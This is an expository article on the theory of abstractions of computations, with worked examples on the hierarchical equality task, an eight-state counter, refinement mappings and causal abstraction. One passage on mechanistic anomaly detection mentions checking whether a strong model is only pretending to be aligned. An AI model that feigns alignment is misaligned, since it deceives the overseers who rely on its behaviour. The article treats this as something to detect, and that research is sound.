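# Abstractions of Computations: Checking Whether a High-Level Description Matches What a System Computes

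## What it means for a system to carry out a described computation

An abstraction of a computation is a simplified description of how a system gets from its inputs to its outputs. For example, programmers may write "sort this list" in pseudocode without choosing a sorting algorithm, and they can follow machine code without thinking about the logic gates underneath. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that looks for understandable algorithms inside neural networks, make similar claims about the steps a network follows, although nobody programmed those steps by hand. Such a claim can be wrong even when all the network's answers are correct, because the network may reach them in another way. The theory of abstractions of computations is about what makes such claims true and how to check them.

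A small task from psychology shows the difficulty. In the hierarchical equality task, a subject sees two pairs of objects and says whether both pairs match or both differ. Two diamonds and two smiling faces call for a yes. So do a diamond with a square and a smile with a frown, since both pairs differ. Two diamonds next to a smile and a frown call for a no. Premack introduced a version in 1983, and humans and chimpanzees manage the task while pigeons so far have not. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, write the obvious algorithm as a circuit with four inputs, A1 to A4, each of them 0 or 1:

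- B1 is 1 if A1 equals A2, and 0 otherwise.
- B2 is 1 if A3 equals A4, and 0 otherwise.
- C, the answer, is 1 if B1 equals B2, and 0 otherwise.

Four two-valued inputs allow only 16 combinations, so a table with 16 rows gives the same answers. A program that looks up its answer in this table never compares A1 with A2. With two-valued inputs, C is 1 exactly when the number of ones among the four inputs is even, so a program that counts ones also gets every case right. So does a circuit that compares the wrong pairs, A1 with A3 and A2 with A4. Someone who checked all 16 inputs would still not know which of these procedures was running.

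The algorithm, the circuit and the table behave differently when the input includes a new kind of object. Given two squares followed by a circle and a triangle, the obvious algorithm outputs no, because the first pair matches and the second does not. The circuit with the wrong pairing compares the first square with the circle and the second square with the triangle. Both pairs differ, so it outputs yes. The table has no row for this input.

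### Computations, networks and interventions

A computation can be written as a graph in which each node holds a variable, and a function computes that variable from the nodes that feed into it. The equality circuit has seven nodes, four for the inputs and three for B1, B2 and C. A computation can also be described as a state that changes step by step. *Research agenda* (Jenner, 2023) does this with a set of possible memory states, a function that performs one step, a test for whether the computation has finished, and rules for encoding inputs and decoding outputs. For a Turing machine, the textbook model of a computer, the memory state is the tape together with the machine's internal register. A graph converts easily into this form if we fix an order for computing the nodes and let the memory state list every node's value, with "undefined" for those not yet computed. The equality circuit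 then starts with its four input values and computes B1, B2 and C in three steps.

A neural network is a graph of this kind, usually a very large one, with its units arranged in layers. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the values in the previous layer and applies a simple non-linear function to it. The resulting values are the network's activations. Geiger, Harding and Icard built a network by hand for the equality task, with four inputs, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. Its non-linear function, ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

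The first hidden layer computes ReLU(A1 − A2) and ReLU(A2 − A1), and does the same for A3 and A4. If a pair matches, both of its units are at 0; if it differs, one of them is at 1. Call the sum of the first two activations p and the sum of the other two q, so that p and q are 0 for a matching pair and 1 for a differing one. The second layer computes ReLU(p − q), ReLU(q − p), p and q. The output unit adds the first two of these and subtracts 0.99 times each of the others, which comes to

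ReLU( |p − q| − 0.99 (p + q) ).

Two matching pairs give 0. Two differing pairs give −1.98, which ReLU turns into 0. One of each gives 0.01. An output of 0 therefore means yes and anything above it means no. (The published weight matrix has the two 0.99 entries as positive numbers. With those signs the network would output 1.98 for two differing pairs and get them wrong.)

The low-level computation consists of the network's activations and the functions that link them. The high-level description is the circuit with B1, B2 and C. Nothing in the network is labeled "B1", so anyone who proposes this description must also specify that the first two hidden units correspond to B1 and that they encode a match by having equal activations.

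This addition has some content because we can intervene on a computation, which means setting part of it to a chosen value and letting the rest run. On the input 1, 1, 0, 0, the circuit's B1, B2 and C are all 1. Forcing B1 to 0 and leaving everything else alone changes C to 0. In the network, the first two hidden units are both 0 on the same input. Forcing the first one to 1, as if the first pair had differed, raises the output from 0 to 0.01, which again means a change from yes to no. The description therefore predicted the effect of changing a value inside the network. The lookup table has no intermediate value to change in this way.

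A system can contain the information a description mentions without using it to produce the output, as another circuit from the same paper shows. One of its variables, D1, compares A1 with A2 exactly as B1 does. A second variable, D2, computes the entire answer directly from the four inputs, and C copies D2. On every input, D1 has the value that B1 would have, and the outputs agree too. But nothing downstream uses D1, so setting it to the opposite value doesn't change C, and D1 cannot simply stand in for B1. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) make the same point against probes, small classifiers that researchers train to read information from a network's activations. A probe can succeed on activations that play no part in producing the output.

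The underlying view comes from the study of causation. According to Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, having a particular causal structure means satisfying certain counterfactual statements, which describe what would happen under particular interventions. Symbolic programs and neural networks can both satisfy such statements, so the two can be compared.

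### Why anyone wants the inside to match

Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* points out that a neural network is a closed, deterministic system, and anyone with the weights can trace every operation. But large networks have so many operations that tracing them does not answer the questions people have, such as whether the network is robust to a certain kind of input, treats groups fairly, or is safe to deploy. Some simplification is therefore unavoidable.

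A simplification can be useful without respecting the network's inner workings. Jenner raises this objection to his own project, conceding that a simple Python program with an entirely different algorithm would still be massively useful if its outputs were guaranteed to closely approximate the network's. He hypothesises, however, that for complicated computations, approximating the internal structure is the most tractable way to get a robust approximation of the outputs. He admits that he has little support for this beyond its seeming plausible and holding in some examples. He also limits its scope, since for a narrow range of inputs one could just train a simpler model from scratch, though with no assurance that it would generalise as the original does.

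For the equality task with two-valued inputs, 16 checks can guarantee that the description matches the system. A network that takes images or text has too many possible inputs to check them all, so a test set covers only a sample. In *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026) trained ordinary image classifiers on 60,000 pictures of three handwritten digits in which the colour of the ink went with the size of the digit. The networks made no errors on held-out pictures of the same kind. When the researchers edited a single digit, the networks' outputs differed from the labels based on the digits' shapes in 26% of cases. Labels based on colour alone differ from the shape-based labels equally often, as one would expect if the networks were using ink colour. More pictures of the same kind would not have exposed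 this, since shape and colour always go together in them.

That is evidence for the negative half of Jenner's hypothesis, that agreement on a sample of outputs can be a poor guide to behaviour on other inputs. There is less evidence for the positive half, that knowledge of a system's internals is a better guide. Geiger, Harding and Icard argue for it from the equality task. A child who solves the task by the obvious algorithm, and can tell an upward arrow from a downward one, should also manage when arrows replace faces, because the new objects only have to take the place of A3 and A4. They also cite a 2025 result by Huang and colleagues, who found that locating causally meaningful variables in a network helped to predict its behaviour on variants of a task, for instance when a question about prices switches from one currency to another. But they caution that researchers find such variables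 using a particular set of inputs, and the variables may not play the same role on others. Narrow sampling can therefore be a problem for matching internals as well as outputs.

Even with a guarantee, the Python program would be unsuitable for some uses, such as editing the network. To change one part of what a network does, an engineer needs to know which activations carry it, and a program that uses a different algorithm doesn't provide that information. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) mentions that Meng and colleagues tested a claim about where the language model GPT-2 stores facts by replacing the activations there, after which the model behaved as though the altered fact were true.

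A description of a system's internal computation can also help detect unusual mechanisms. Mechanistic anomaly detection aims to flag an output that arises in a different way from earlier outputs, even if the output itself looks normal. For example, a network might compare the objects on nearly every input but use a memorised answer for a few. Its outputs would all be correct, and only a description of the inside could separate the two cases. Redwood Research considers a more worrying situation, in which people trust a weak model but not a strong one that acts the same way. The structure of an explanation for why both act alike might reveal whether the strong model is only pretending to be aligned. No human would have to understand the explanation, as long as a mechanical procedure could process it.

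Computer scientists already use abstractions to prove theorems and verify programs more efficiently, without anyone needing to read the abstractions. Jenner doubts that formal verification will work for the properties people care about most in neural networks, but thinks the underlying ideas might still apply to these networks.

### Who took up the problem

Philosophers of mind had asked since the 1960s when a physical system counts as implementing an algorithm, and from 2017 on, researchers in causal inference worked out when one causal model is an abstraction of another. The work on neural networks began with Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020), in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*. They studied whether a language model, BERT, could judge when one sentence follows from another if the two differ in a single word. The target algorithm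 is short: find the relation between the two words, and reverse it if the sentences contain "not". ("Dance" entails "move", but "not move" entails "not dance".)

Before any training on negated examples, BERT got 94.4% of examples right without negation and 2.2% with it. After such training, it got 90.0% right on negated sentences whose substituted words had not occurred in that training. The three authors still considered this weak evidence about BERT's internal structure, because no formal relationship connects success on such a test with any particular structure. They therefore ran about 7 million swaps at one location in the network, chosen from 36 candidates, each replacing the activations for one example with those for another. They found four groups of examples, with 98, 63, 47 and 37 members, within which BERT responded to every swap as the algorithm predicted. The dataset held 2,678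 examples, so they showed only a partial match. A blind search for groups is also an odd way to get a result, although they estimated that random effects would almost never produce even one group larger than 20.

The 2020 paper acknowledged that its method lacked a formal grounding. Geiger and colleagues supplied one the following year by connecting the swaps to the theory of causal abstraction. Their introductory example is a network that sums three numbers. If the network adds the first two and stores the subtotal at some location, then replacing that subtotal with the subtotal of 4 and 5 while the network processes 1, 2 and 3 should produce 12. The Stanford AI Lab reports that later work by the same circle of researchers found networks that had perfect accuracy on their task but failed some of these tests. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) proposes the theory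 as a foundation for mechanistic interpretability as a whole.

In 2022 Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety laboratory, objected that interpretability researchers were checking each explanation by whatever means seemed suitable, which took a deep understanding of every case and much personal judgment. It proposed replacing this with a single mechanical test called causal scrubbing, which resamples everything that a hypothesis treats as irrelevant and checks whether the behaviour survives. Buck Shlegeris, who co-wrote the work, later described its core contribution as negative results about interpretability, which led the team to abandon the field a few months afterwards. He also doubted that anyone had yet produced a very faithful explanation of a network beyond toy size.

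Jenner published his agenda in early 2023, after about two months of work and without theorems or experiments. He wanted a more general framework than either predecessor, one that would cover abstractions of any computation, with neural networks as the case of most interest. Eventually, he wanted an algorithm that would search for good abstractions automatically. The framework centres on one requirement, that taking a step and then simplifying should give the same result as simplifying and then taking the step.

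## Stating the claim as a map between states

Jenner's framework puts an exact condition on a high-level description together with the rule for reading its variables off the low-level states. Of the five parts of a computation in his set-up, call the set of memory states M, the step function f, the halting test τ, the input encoding i and the output decoding o. To run the computation on an input x, we start from i(x), apply f until τ is true, and then apply o. (A computation that never halts on some input needs a default output there.)

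An abstraction map is a function A from M to a set M′ of abstract states, usually a smaller set. So far any function qualifies, including one that has nothing to do with how the computation works. *Research agenda* therefore also requires a step function f′ that works on abstract states alone and keeps pace with f. From any memory state, we can take a real step and then simplify the result, or simplify first and then take an abstract step. Both routes must end at the same abstract state:

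A(f(m)) = f′(A(m)) for every m in M.

Mathematicians draw the two routes as two ways around a square. The commuting condition is that the routes always agree, in which case the square is called commutative.

We can check it without guessing f′. If A gives two states m and n the same abstract value, then f′ must return the same result for both, because it takes only this value as input. The successors f(m) and f(n) must therefore also share an abstract value. If this holds for every pair that A merges, a suitable f′ exists, and A determines it on every abstract state that A uses, so the person making the claim chooses only A.

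### A counter with eight states

Suppose a counter has memory states 0 to 7, adds 1 at each step, and returns to 0 after 7. Suppose also that A maps each state to its remainder modulo 2, which shows whether the count is even or odd. Every step, including the one from 7 to 0, changes even to odd or odd to even. So f′ swaps the two values, and the condition holds.

In binary, the count has three bits, and the lowest is the remainder modulo 2. Suppose A instead keeps only the top bit, which is 0 for states 0 to 3 and 1 for states 4 to 7. States 2 and 3 both have a top bit of 0, but 2 goes to 3, where the top bit is still 0, while 3 goes to 4, where it is 1. The top bit alone therefore doesn't determine its next value, so no f′ exists. The two bits behave differently because carries move only from lower bits to higher ones.

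We can try to repair the map by adding the information it lacks. In each round, we separate any states that share an abstract value but whose successors do not:

- Start: {0, 1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6, 7}
- Round 1: {0, 1, 2}, {3}, {4, 5, 6}, {7}
- Round 2: {0, 1}, {2}, {3}, {4, 5}, {6}, {7}
- Round 3: every state on its own

The coarsest consistent abstraction that gives the top bit is the whole counter. If an abstract state determines the current top bit and the next abstract state, it determines all future top bits. The sequence of top bits is 00001111 from state 0 and 00011110 from state 1, and it is different for each of the eight states, so the abstraction must distinguish them all. Apart from renaming, the counter has only four consistent abstractions, the remainders modulo 1, 2, 4 and 8, and only the last determines the top bit.

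A researcher who found a part of a network that tracked the top bit would have found a real variable of the computation, but she could not state an algorithm using that variable alone.

### Maps that fit every computation

Some maps satisfy the condition for any computation. A can leave each state unchanged, with f′ equal to f. It can also send every state to a single abstract state, which f′ maps to itself. Or A can run the computation to its end from the state it receives and keep only the final output. A step does not change the eventual output, so f′ then leaves the abstract state unchanged.

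On the input 1, 1, 0, 0, this last map gives the equality circuit the abstract state 1 before the circuit has compared anything, and the state stays at 1 throughout. The lookup table and the circuit that compares the wrong pairs get the same description. The map does all the computing, so its success is not evidence of how any of these systems reaches its answer.

Jenner therefore adds two requirements. The abstraction should be minimal under some measure of size or complexity, which rules out keeping everything. It should also help predict the aspects of the output that we care about, which an abstraction that discards everything would not do. He thought these requirements and the commuting condition might be enough, but admitted that they were vague and that this hid much of the difficulty. He also hoped that abstractions meeting these conditions would reflect the computation's real structure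 without a separate requirement.

We can make "minimal" exact by calling one abstraction coarser than another if we can work out its value from the other's value. Many pairs are not comparable in this sense. For example, neither the lowest bit of the counter nor the top bit determines the other. So it was unclear whether the consistent abstractions that contain a given piece of information always include a unique coarsest one.

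Jenner later proved that it does. His proof uses an operation that adds to an abstraction whatever is needed to predict its next value. An abstraction is consistent exactly when this operation adds nothing. The Knaster–Tarski fixed-point theorem applies to such operations and guarantees a unique coarsest consistent abstraction. The rounds of separation for the counter apply the same operation by hand.

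In a note added to *Research agenda*, he nevertheless says he does not consider the result important progress. If we want information only about the output, the minimal abstraction is the map that finishes the computation, which makes the proof trivial and the abstraction useless. For the equality task, it discards B1 and B2, the variables that distinguish the obvious algorithm from the table. If we want information about an intermediate state, the minimal abstraction can be the entire computation, as with the counter's top bit. We usually have to accept approximate agreement, and then we have to trade consistency, size and information against each other.

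He concluded that the map A should be simple, either short to describe or easy to compute. This requirement separates the cases here, because reading B1 off the hand-built network takes one comparison between two hidden units, whereas the map that finishes the computation has to contain the rest of the network. But it doesn't specify how simple the map must be.

### Parts, modules and trees

Jenner tested the framework on ways people already simplify computations. In his view, most interpretability work on circuits keeps some nodes of a network and forgets the others. Keeping A1, A2 and B1 in the equality circuit works, because B1 depends only on A1 and A2. If we keep B1 and C but drop B2, however, the abstract step for C lacks one of its inputs and needs a substitute. Always using 0 gives the wrong answer on the 8 of 16 inputs in which the second pair matches. Drawing B2 from a randomly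 chosen input instead gives either answer with probability one half, which at least represents what we can infer about C from the remaining variables. *Research agenda* connects this to the choice of replacement values when interpretability researchers disable part of a network, and Jenner expects resampled values to be generally better than zeros.

Another common simplification is to merge nodes into modules. In the equality circuit, B1 and B2 could become one module, "compare the pairs", which passes both results to C. The merged graph must not contain a loop. If a computation runs through three nodes in a row, we cannot merge the outer two and leave the middle one separate, because the merged module would depend on its own output. The natural map labels a module "undefined" until all its nodes have values. But the circuit computes B1 and B2 in separate steps, so the module is still undefined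 after the first step and has a value after the second. The same abstract state therefore has two different successors. Jenner avoids this by storing the current position in the computation alongside the modules, a fix he calls a bit inelegant.

His example of an unusual abstraction concerns circuits that compute whether all their inputs are 1. Such a circuit can be a tree of AND gates, with many possible shapes, or it can use other gates. He defines A as the AND of the frontier, meaning all the values that later steps still need. In a tree of AND gates, this value never changes. With inputs 1, 1, 1, 0, it starts at 0. After the first gate combines two of the 1s, the frontier is 1, 1, 0 and its AND is still 0. So f′ leaves this value unchanged, and deep and shallow trees get the same description.

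A circuit of NOT and OR gates can compute the same function, but it fails the test. With two inputs, both 1, the number starts at 1, drops to 0 after a NOT gate inverts the first input, and returns to 1 only at the last gate. The abstract value 0 is therefore sometimes followed by 0 and sometimes by 1. In a tree of AND gates, this map gives the same values as the map that finishes the computation. But its rule doesn't use the remaining gates, so a circuit can fail the test, which makes passing evidence about the gates inside.

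The choice of memory state also affects what counts as an abstraction. Jenner notes that a description meant for only some of a circuit's inputs works if the memory keeps old values. If the circuit discards inputs it no longer needs, a later state may not show whether the computation started from one of the intended inputs. He was unsure whether this was a fault in the framework or a sign that such descriptions are inherently odd.

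### Several low-level steps for one high-level step

A universal Turing machine takes a coded description of another machine and an input, and computes what that machine would output. If we fix the coded machine, it is a natural abstraction of the universal machine's computation. The usual constructions store the coded machine's state and tape in a fairly direct form, so the map is easy to write. But the universal machine takes many steps to simulate one step of the coded machine, and the commuting condition pairs steps one to one. Jenner could store a position to handle the modules, but he did not know whether anything similar would work here.

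He also imagines a universal machine that translates the coded machine into a different one with the same outputs, then imitates the translation. The original machine might then be a false description of what happens inside the universal machine. If the framework could detect this, he would count that in its favour.

The hand-built equality network shows the same difficulty on a small scale. It takes three steps, through two hidden layers and the output unit, while the algorithm takes two if it compares both pairs at once. After the first layer, the two units for each pair are equal if the pair matches. After the second layer, the last two units still reveal which pairs match. A map that reports B1 and B2 after both layers therefore gives the same abstract state twice in a row, so f′ would have to send that state first to itself and then to the answer, which no function can do. The map can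 avoid this by reporting C after the second layer, where the first two units are both 0 exactly when B1 equals B2. The network's last step then leaves the abstract state unchanged, because the algorithm has already finished.

A reader who commented on *Research agenda* proposed a more general repair. From each unfinished state m, the computation would only have to reach, after some number of steps, a state whose abstract value is f′(A(m)). Jenner replied that A would still have to assign values to the states in between, which may not be possible. Halfway through an update, for example, a universal machine's tape may hold neither the old state of the imitated machine nor the new one. The commenter then suggested leaving A undefined on such states, provided the computation always goes on to one where A has a value. Jenner preferred to make the choice of moments part of the abstraction. If k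 is the number of steps from m to the next chosen moment, the condition becomes

A(fᵏ(m)) = f′(A(m)),

where fᵏ means f applied k times. He thought the harder practical problem would be to search efficiently for good moments.

This change lets the counter's top bit satisfy the condition. If four steps count as one, every state moves to the opposite half of the cycle, so the top bit flips each time. But if eight steps count as one, every state returns to itself, and any map satisfies the condition with an f′ that leaves every state unchanged. The freedom to choose moments therefore makes both good and bad descriptions easier to fit.

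Computer scientists who verify software had already dealt with unequal steps in another way. In *The Existence of Refinement Mappings*, Abadi and Lamport (1988) let each low-level step correspond either to a high-level step or to no high-level change, which they call stuttering. Lamport and Merz (2020) illustrate why in *Prophecy Made Simple*, using a clock that shows hours and minutes. Only the minutes change in the 59 steps between two changes of the hour, so a description of the hour display has to permit steps that leave the hour the same.

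With stuttering allowed, the counter's top two bits match a machine that counts from 0 to 3 and starts again. Their value runs 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, so each step either leaves it unchanged or moves it on by one. The match rules out some sequences, such as one that jumps from 1 to 3. The top bit alone matches a machine that switches between 0 and 1, but only trivially, because any sequence of zeros and ones consists of switches and pauses. In both cases, allowing stuttering means the description no longer predicts when the next change will come, which Jenner's f′ has to do.

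Jenner expected moderate extensions of his framework to cover steps of different lengths and approximate agreement. He was less confident about how it represents a computation. A network can be hard to understand because it is too large or because its format, numerical weights, is unfamiliar to people. Describing a computation as states and steps helps with size but doesn't address format, and he wondered whether format should be a separate problem.

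### Older versions of the same diagram

*Abstractions as morphisms between (co)algebras*, a companion post by Jenner, acknowledges that the idea is far from new. In computer science it goes back at least to a handwritten 1970 memo by Robin Milner, described in *where simulation came from* (2025). Milner observed that programmers often store data in an awkward but efficient form while still thinking in terms of a more natural one. One of his examples is a program that replaces every occurrence of a character in a text with a string, so that replacing "o" in "foo" with "bar" gives "fbarbar". The real program moves characters between arrays, but the programmer has in mind an ideal program that works on strings and "never got written". Milner set out to define the correspondence between the two programs, which he called simulation. If the ideal program always terminates with the right answer,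 so does any real program that simulates it.

To prove a simulation, one lists the pairs of corresponding states and checks each pair's next steps, without reasoning about whole runs. Davide Sangiorgi, a former student of Milner's whose history of the subject is quoted in *where simulation came from*, suggests that this local method was perhaps the most important contribution of the early papers. The method also makes the commuting condition attractive for networks, because checking single steps can cover runs that nobody has tried.

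Milner (1971), in *An Algebraic Definition of Simulation Between Programs*, grouped together programs that simulate each other, ignoring details such as how a program presents its data or controls the order of its steps. He regarded each group as an approximation to an algorithm. Interpretability researchers mean something close to this when they say that two networks "do the same thing inside".

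The modern definition replaces the map with a relation, so that one low-level state may correspond to several high-level ones, and it allows systems with a choice of next step. A high-level system simulates a low-level one if, whenever two states correspond and the low-level system can take a step, the high-level system can take a step to a state that corresponds to the low-level system's new state. The high-level system can then match everything the low-level one does, but may be able to do more. Bisimulation requires the same relation to work in both directions, so neither system has options that the other lacks. Researchers in computer science, modal logic and set theory discovered bisimulation at roughly the same time, according to *Origins of bisimulation and coinduction* (Sangiorgi, 2011).

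Abadi and Lamport describe two systems that each display ten arbitrary values in a row. The first picks all ten before it displays any, and the second picks each value as it displays it. They can produce the same sequences, but once the first value has appeared, the next is already fixed only in the first system. The second system can therefore simulate the first, but the first can't simulate the second, so they are not bisimilar. Where every state has exactly one next step, as in Jenner's framework, a map that satisfies the commuting condition works in both directions, and the distinction between one-way simulation and bisimulation disappears. Jenner considered one-way simulation the more promising model for abstraction in general, since an abstraction is supposed to leave things out.

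Abstract interpretation, which Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in the 1970s to analyse programs, weakens the condition in another way. Its abstract values stand for sets of states, and one state can fall under many of them, as the counter's state 5 falls under "odd", "4 to 7" and "anything". The abstract step must produce a value that covers every state the real step could lead to, and it may cover others as well. For the counter, the abstract step takes "top bit 0" to "top bit 0 or 1", which covers every state, and later steps can't narrow it. It takes "0 to 3" to "1 to 4" and then to "2 to 5", which still excludes some states.

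This guarantees only that if the abstract run never includes a forbidden state, no real run reaches one. If the abstract run does include a forbidden state, the cause may be a real fault or only the coarseness of the description. The counter's top bit has no f′ under the commuting condition, but here it always has a safe abstract step, which may be uninformative.

### Refinement mappings and the limits of visible behaviour

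Abadi and Lamport divide each state into a visible part, such as what a screen displays, and an internal part. A refinement mapping takes the states of a lower-level system to those of a higher-level one under four conditions:

- It leaves the visible part unchanged.
- It takes every possible starting state to a possible starting state.
- It takes every lower-level step to a permitted higher-level step or to no change.
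- It takes every complete run to one that meets the higher-level system's further requirements, usually that certain things eventually happen.

Without the last condition, a system that got stuck could pass by stuttering forever. If all four conditions hold, the lower-level system never shows visible behaviour that the higher-level one forbids.

Lamport and Merz work through a system that receives whole numbers one at a time and, after each, outputs the average so far. The higher-level version stores a count and a sum, and the lower-level version stores the full list. The mapping takes the list to its length and total, leaving out the last number if the system has not yet produced the output for it. This is necessary because the lower-level version adds a number to its list on arrival, but the higher-level version updates its count and sum only when it produces the output.

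They also point out that the condition on steps need not hold for states that no run can reach, such as a list with a non-number in it. Jenner's equation is stricter because it covers every memory state, and the equality network fails it. All four inputs match the description's rules, but suppose we set the first two hidden units to 1 and the other two to 0, which no two-valued input does. Both pairs of units are equal, so the map gives B1 = B2 = 1 and the algorithm outputs yes. The network outputs 2 − 0.99 × 2 = 0.02, which means no. Anyone who claims that a description matches a network therefore has to specify which states the claim covers.

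A refinement mapping may not exist even if the visible behaviours agree. In one of Abadi and Lamport's examples, the lower-level system alternates between 0 and 1, while the higher-level description has an internal three-bit clock and displays its lowest bit. This is the modulo-8 counter in reverse. Parity is an abstraction of the counter, but the full count cannot be recovered from it. A mapping can also fail to exist because the description takes too many steps. Suppose two clocks display hours and minutes and keep seconds internally, one advancing by one second per step and the other by ten. Rounding down to the nearest ten seconds maps the one-second clock onto the ten-second clock, with nine stutters for each change. No mapping works in the opposite direction, because the ten-second clock can change the minute every six steps, while the one-second description requires 59 internal steps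 between changes.

Engineers work around such failures by adding auxiliary variables to the lower-level system. These variables must not affect the system's visible behaviour. A history variable records the past. A prophecy variable, which Abadi and Lamport introduced, predicts a later choice and can also slow a system down. Their main theorem shows that, under three technical conditions, adding such variables makes a refinement mapping possible whenever the visible behaviours agree in the required way. One condition is that a finite stretch of visible behaviour leaves only finitely many possibilities for the internal states. Lamport and Merz report that the original prophecy variables proved too hard to define for realistic examples, and they offer an easier kind.

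This result is welcome in software verification, because customers care about what the system visibly does, but it is a warning for interpretability. The lookup table for the equality task produces its output in one step, while the obvious algorithm takes three. If we add a variable that delays the table's output by two steps, a mapping can compute B1 and B2 from the inputs during the delay and satisfy all four conditions. The table then counts as implementing the algorithm, even though it never makes the algorithm's comparisons. An intervention on B1 would expose the difference, but the conditions so far cover only the steps a system takes without intervention. The theory of causal abstraction adds interventions to these conditions.

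## Adding interventions: the theory of causal abstraction

We can read the earlier graphs, in which a function computes each variable from others, as causal models. Geiger, Harding and Icard call this function the variable's mechanism. The equality circuit and the neural network are both deterministic because the input values determine exactly one value for every other variable, which we can find by working through the graph in order.

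Such a graph is causal because it has a rule for interventions. A hard intervention that sets B2 to 1 replaces B2's mechanism with the constant 1 and leaves all other mechanisms unchanged. B2 then no longer depends on A3 and A4, but C still depends on B2. Supplying an input is also a hard intervention, because it overwrites the default value of 0 that each input variable has. So when we compare two systems on ordinary inputs, we are already comparing the effects of interventions, though only on the inputs.

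Other computations can also be described in terms of variables and interventions. For a Turing machine, the variables can be the tape cells, and an intervention fixes the symbol in a cell so that the machine can't overwrite it. Geiger, Harding and Icard maintain that anyone who explains behaviour by citing a computation relies, at least implicitly, on some choice of variables and interventions.

Interventions distinguish the lookup table with the added delay from the algorithm. The table's extra variables have the right values on every run, but changing B1 in the table has no effect on the output, whereas the same change in the algorithm reverses the answer.

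### Exact transformation

*Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, 2017) gave the definition on which later work builds. One of its motivating examples is total blood cholesterol, which researchers once treated as a cause of heart disease. Trials of diets that raised it gave conflicting results. The total is the sum of two kinds, LDL and HDL. According to the current consensus, LDL is bad for the heart and HDL is good, so two diets can raise the total equally and have opposite effects on heart disease. Total cholesterol fails as a high-level variable for the same reason the counter's top bit did, because it merges states that lead to different results.

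The definition uses two maps. The map τ takes a complete setting of the low-level variables to a setting of the high-level ones, much as A did in Jenner's framework. The map ω takes low-level interventions to high-level interventions. Let Run(L, i) be the complete list of values in a model L after an intervention i. A model H is an exact transformation of L if

τ(Run(L, i)) = Run(H, ω(i))

for every allowed intervention i. We can intervene on the low-level model, run it and translate the result, or translate the intervention and run the high-level model, and we must end up with the same values. (This is the deterministic version. Rubenstein and colleagues include random influences and require the two sides to have the same probability distribution.) The equation is the commuting condition again, but it compares complete runs instead of single steps. It therefore doesn't matter that the equality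 network takes three steps and the algorithm two.

Rubenstein and colleagues put two conditions on ω. First, every allowed high-level intervention must correspond to at least one low-level intervention, so if people can carry out the low-level interventions in the real world, they can also carry out the high-level ones. Second, ω must respect the way interventions build on each other. In one of their examples, a room has two light bulbs and a window, and the only possible interventions are removing bulbs. Removing both bulbs includes removing the first, so the high-level counterpart of removing both must include the counterpart of removing the first.

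Each model includes a list of allowed interventions. In the room, nobody can reach the light switch, so the model has no intervention that turns a bulb on, and an exact transformation does not need to preserve the effects of turning one on.

### Models that match but differ in substance

Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, object that this definition is far too broad. They think an abstraction should ignore only inessential differences, but an exact transformation can relate models that they consider significantly different. They give two reasons, both easy to see in models with two variables.

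One reason is that a convenient choice of probabilities can hide a causal difference between models. Suppose X is a coin flip, and Y is 1 if X matches a second flip and 0 otherwise. In a rival model, Y is just the second flip. If the second coin is fair, Y is 1 half the time in both models, whatever value we give X. Setting Y doesn't affect X in either model. Each model is therefore an exact transformation of the other, using maps that send every value and intervention to itself, even though X influences Y in only one of them. If the second coin were biased, setting X would change the probability that Y is 1 in the first model but not in the rival.

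The other reason is that we can choose ω separately from τ. Suppose that in the low-level model, X is 0 unless someone sets it, and Y copies X. In the high-level model, Y is 0 unless someone sets it, and X copies Y. We allow interventions only on X in the low-level model and only on Y in the high-level one. Let τ leave all values unchanged, and let ω turn "set X to 1" into "set Y to 1". Both variables then end up at 1 in both models, and the equation holds for every allowed intervention, even though X causes Y in the low-level model and Y causes X in the high-level one.

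An election example from Beckers and Halpern shows why the list of allowed interventions matters. In the low-level model, 99 people vote on a proposition, and its supporters can run either or both of two advertisements. The voters form three groups of 33, and members of a group are equally likely to vote for the proposition after seeing the same advertisements. The high-level model keeps only the number of votes for the proposition in each group and which side won. If the only interventions are to run or withhold advertisements, the high-level model is an exact transformation of the low-level one. If someone can also change the third voter's vote, it is unclear which high-level intervention should correspond to that change.

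Beckers and Halpern tighten the definition in stages:

- A uniform transformation relates deterministic models, so that no special choice of probabilities can hide a difference.
- In an abstraction, τ also determines ω. This excludes the pair of copying models, because if τ leaves values unchanged, setting X has to correspond to setting X.
- A strong abstraction takes account of all potential interventions, not just those on a chosen list.
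- In a constructive abstraction, the low-level variables also fall into separate groups, and each high-level variable gets its value from its own group.

Beckers and Halpern expect constructive abstraction to be the most useful in practice, and they show that all of Rubenstein and colleagues' examples satisfy it. *Products, Abstractions and Inclusions of Causal Spaces* (2024) mentions Beckers and Halpern's criticism and proposes a framework that doesn't require choosing ω separately.

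### A separate group for each variable

To claim a constructive abstraction, we assign each high-level variable a non-empty group of low-level variables, with no overlap between groups. For each group, we also give a function π that converts the group's values into a value of the high-level variable. The description leaves out low-level variables that belong to no group. The functions π together make up τ and also determine ω. The map ω applies to interventions that set complete groups, and π gives the corresponding high-level values. The claim is true if τ and ω form an exact transformation.

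Beckers and Halpern require π to be defined for every state of its group. *Causal Abstraction*, by Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, allows π to be undefined for some states, and the description then does not cover interventions that produce those states.

They also prove that every such simplification breaks down into three operations: leaving variables out, merging variables and merging values. Their example is bubble sort, which repeatedly passes through a list and swaps neighbours that are in the wrong order. Leaving out the individual comparisons gives a model that contains only the list after each pass. Then, for each position in the list, we can merge the variables for its contents after each pass into one variable, which records the position's whole history. Finally, we can merge all histories that end with the same number. The resulting model maps an unsorted list to a sorted one,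 without the steps in between.

Merging values can also make a causal claim more accurate. In a well-known philosophical example from Yablo, a bird is trained to peck at anything red. Saying that the bird pecked at a target because it was crimson would be misleading, since the bird would have pecked at a scarlet target too. A variable with the values "red" and "not red" separates the targets the bird pecks from those it doesn't.

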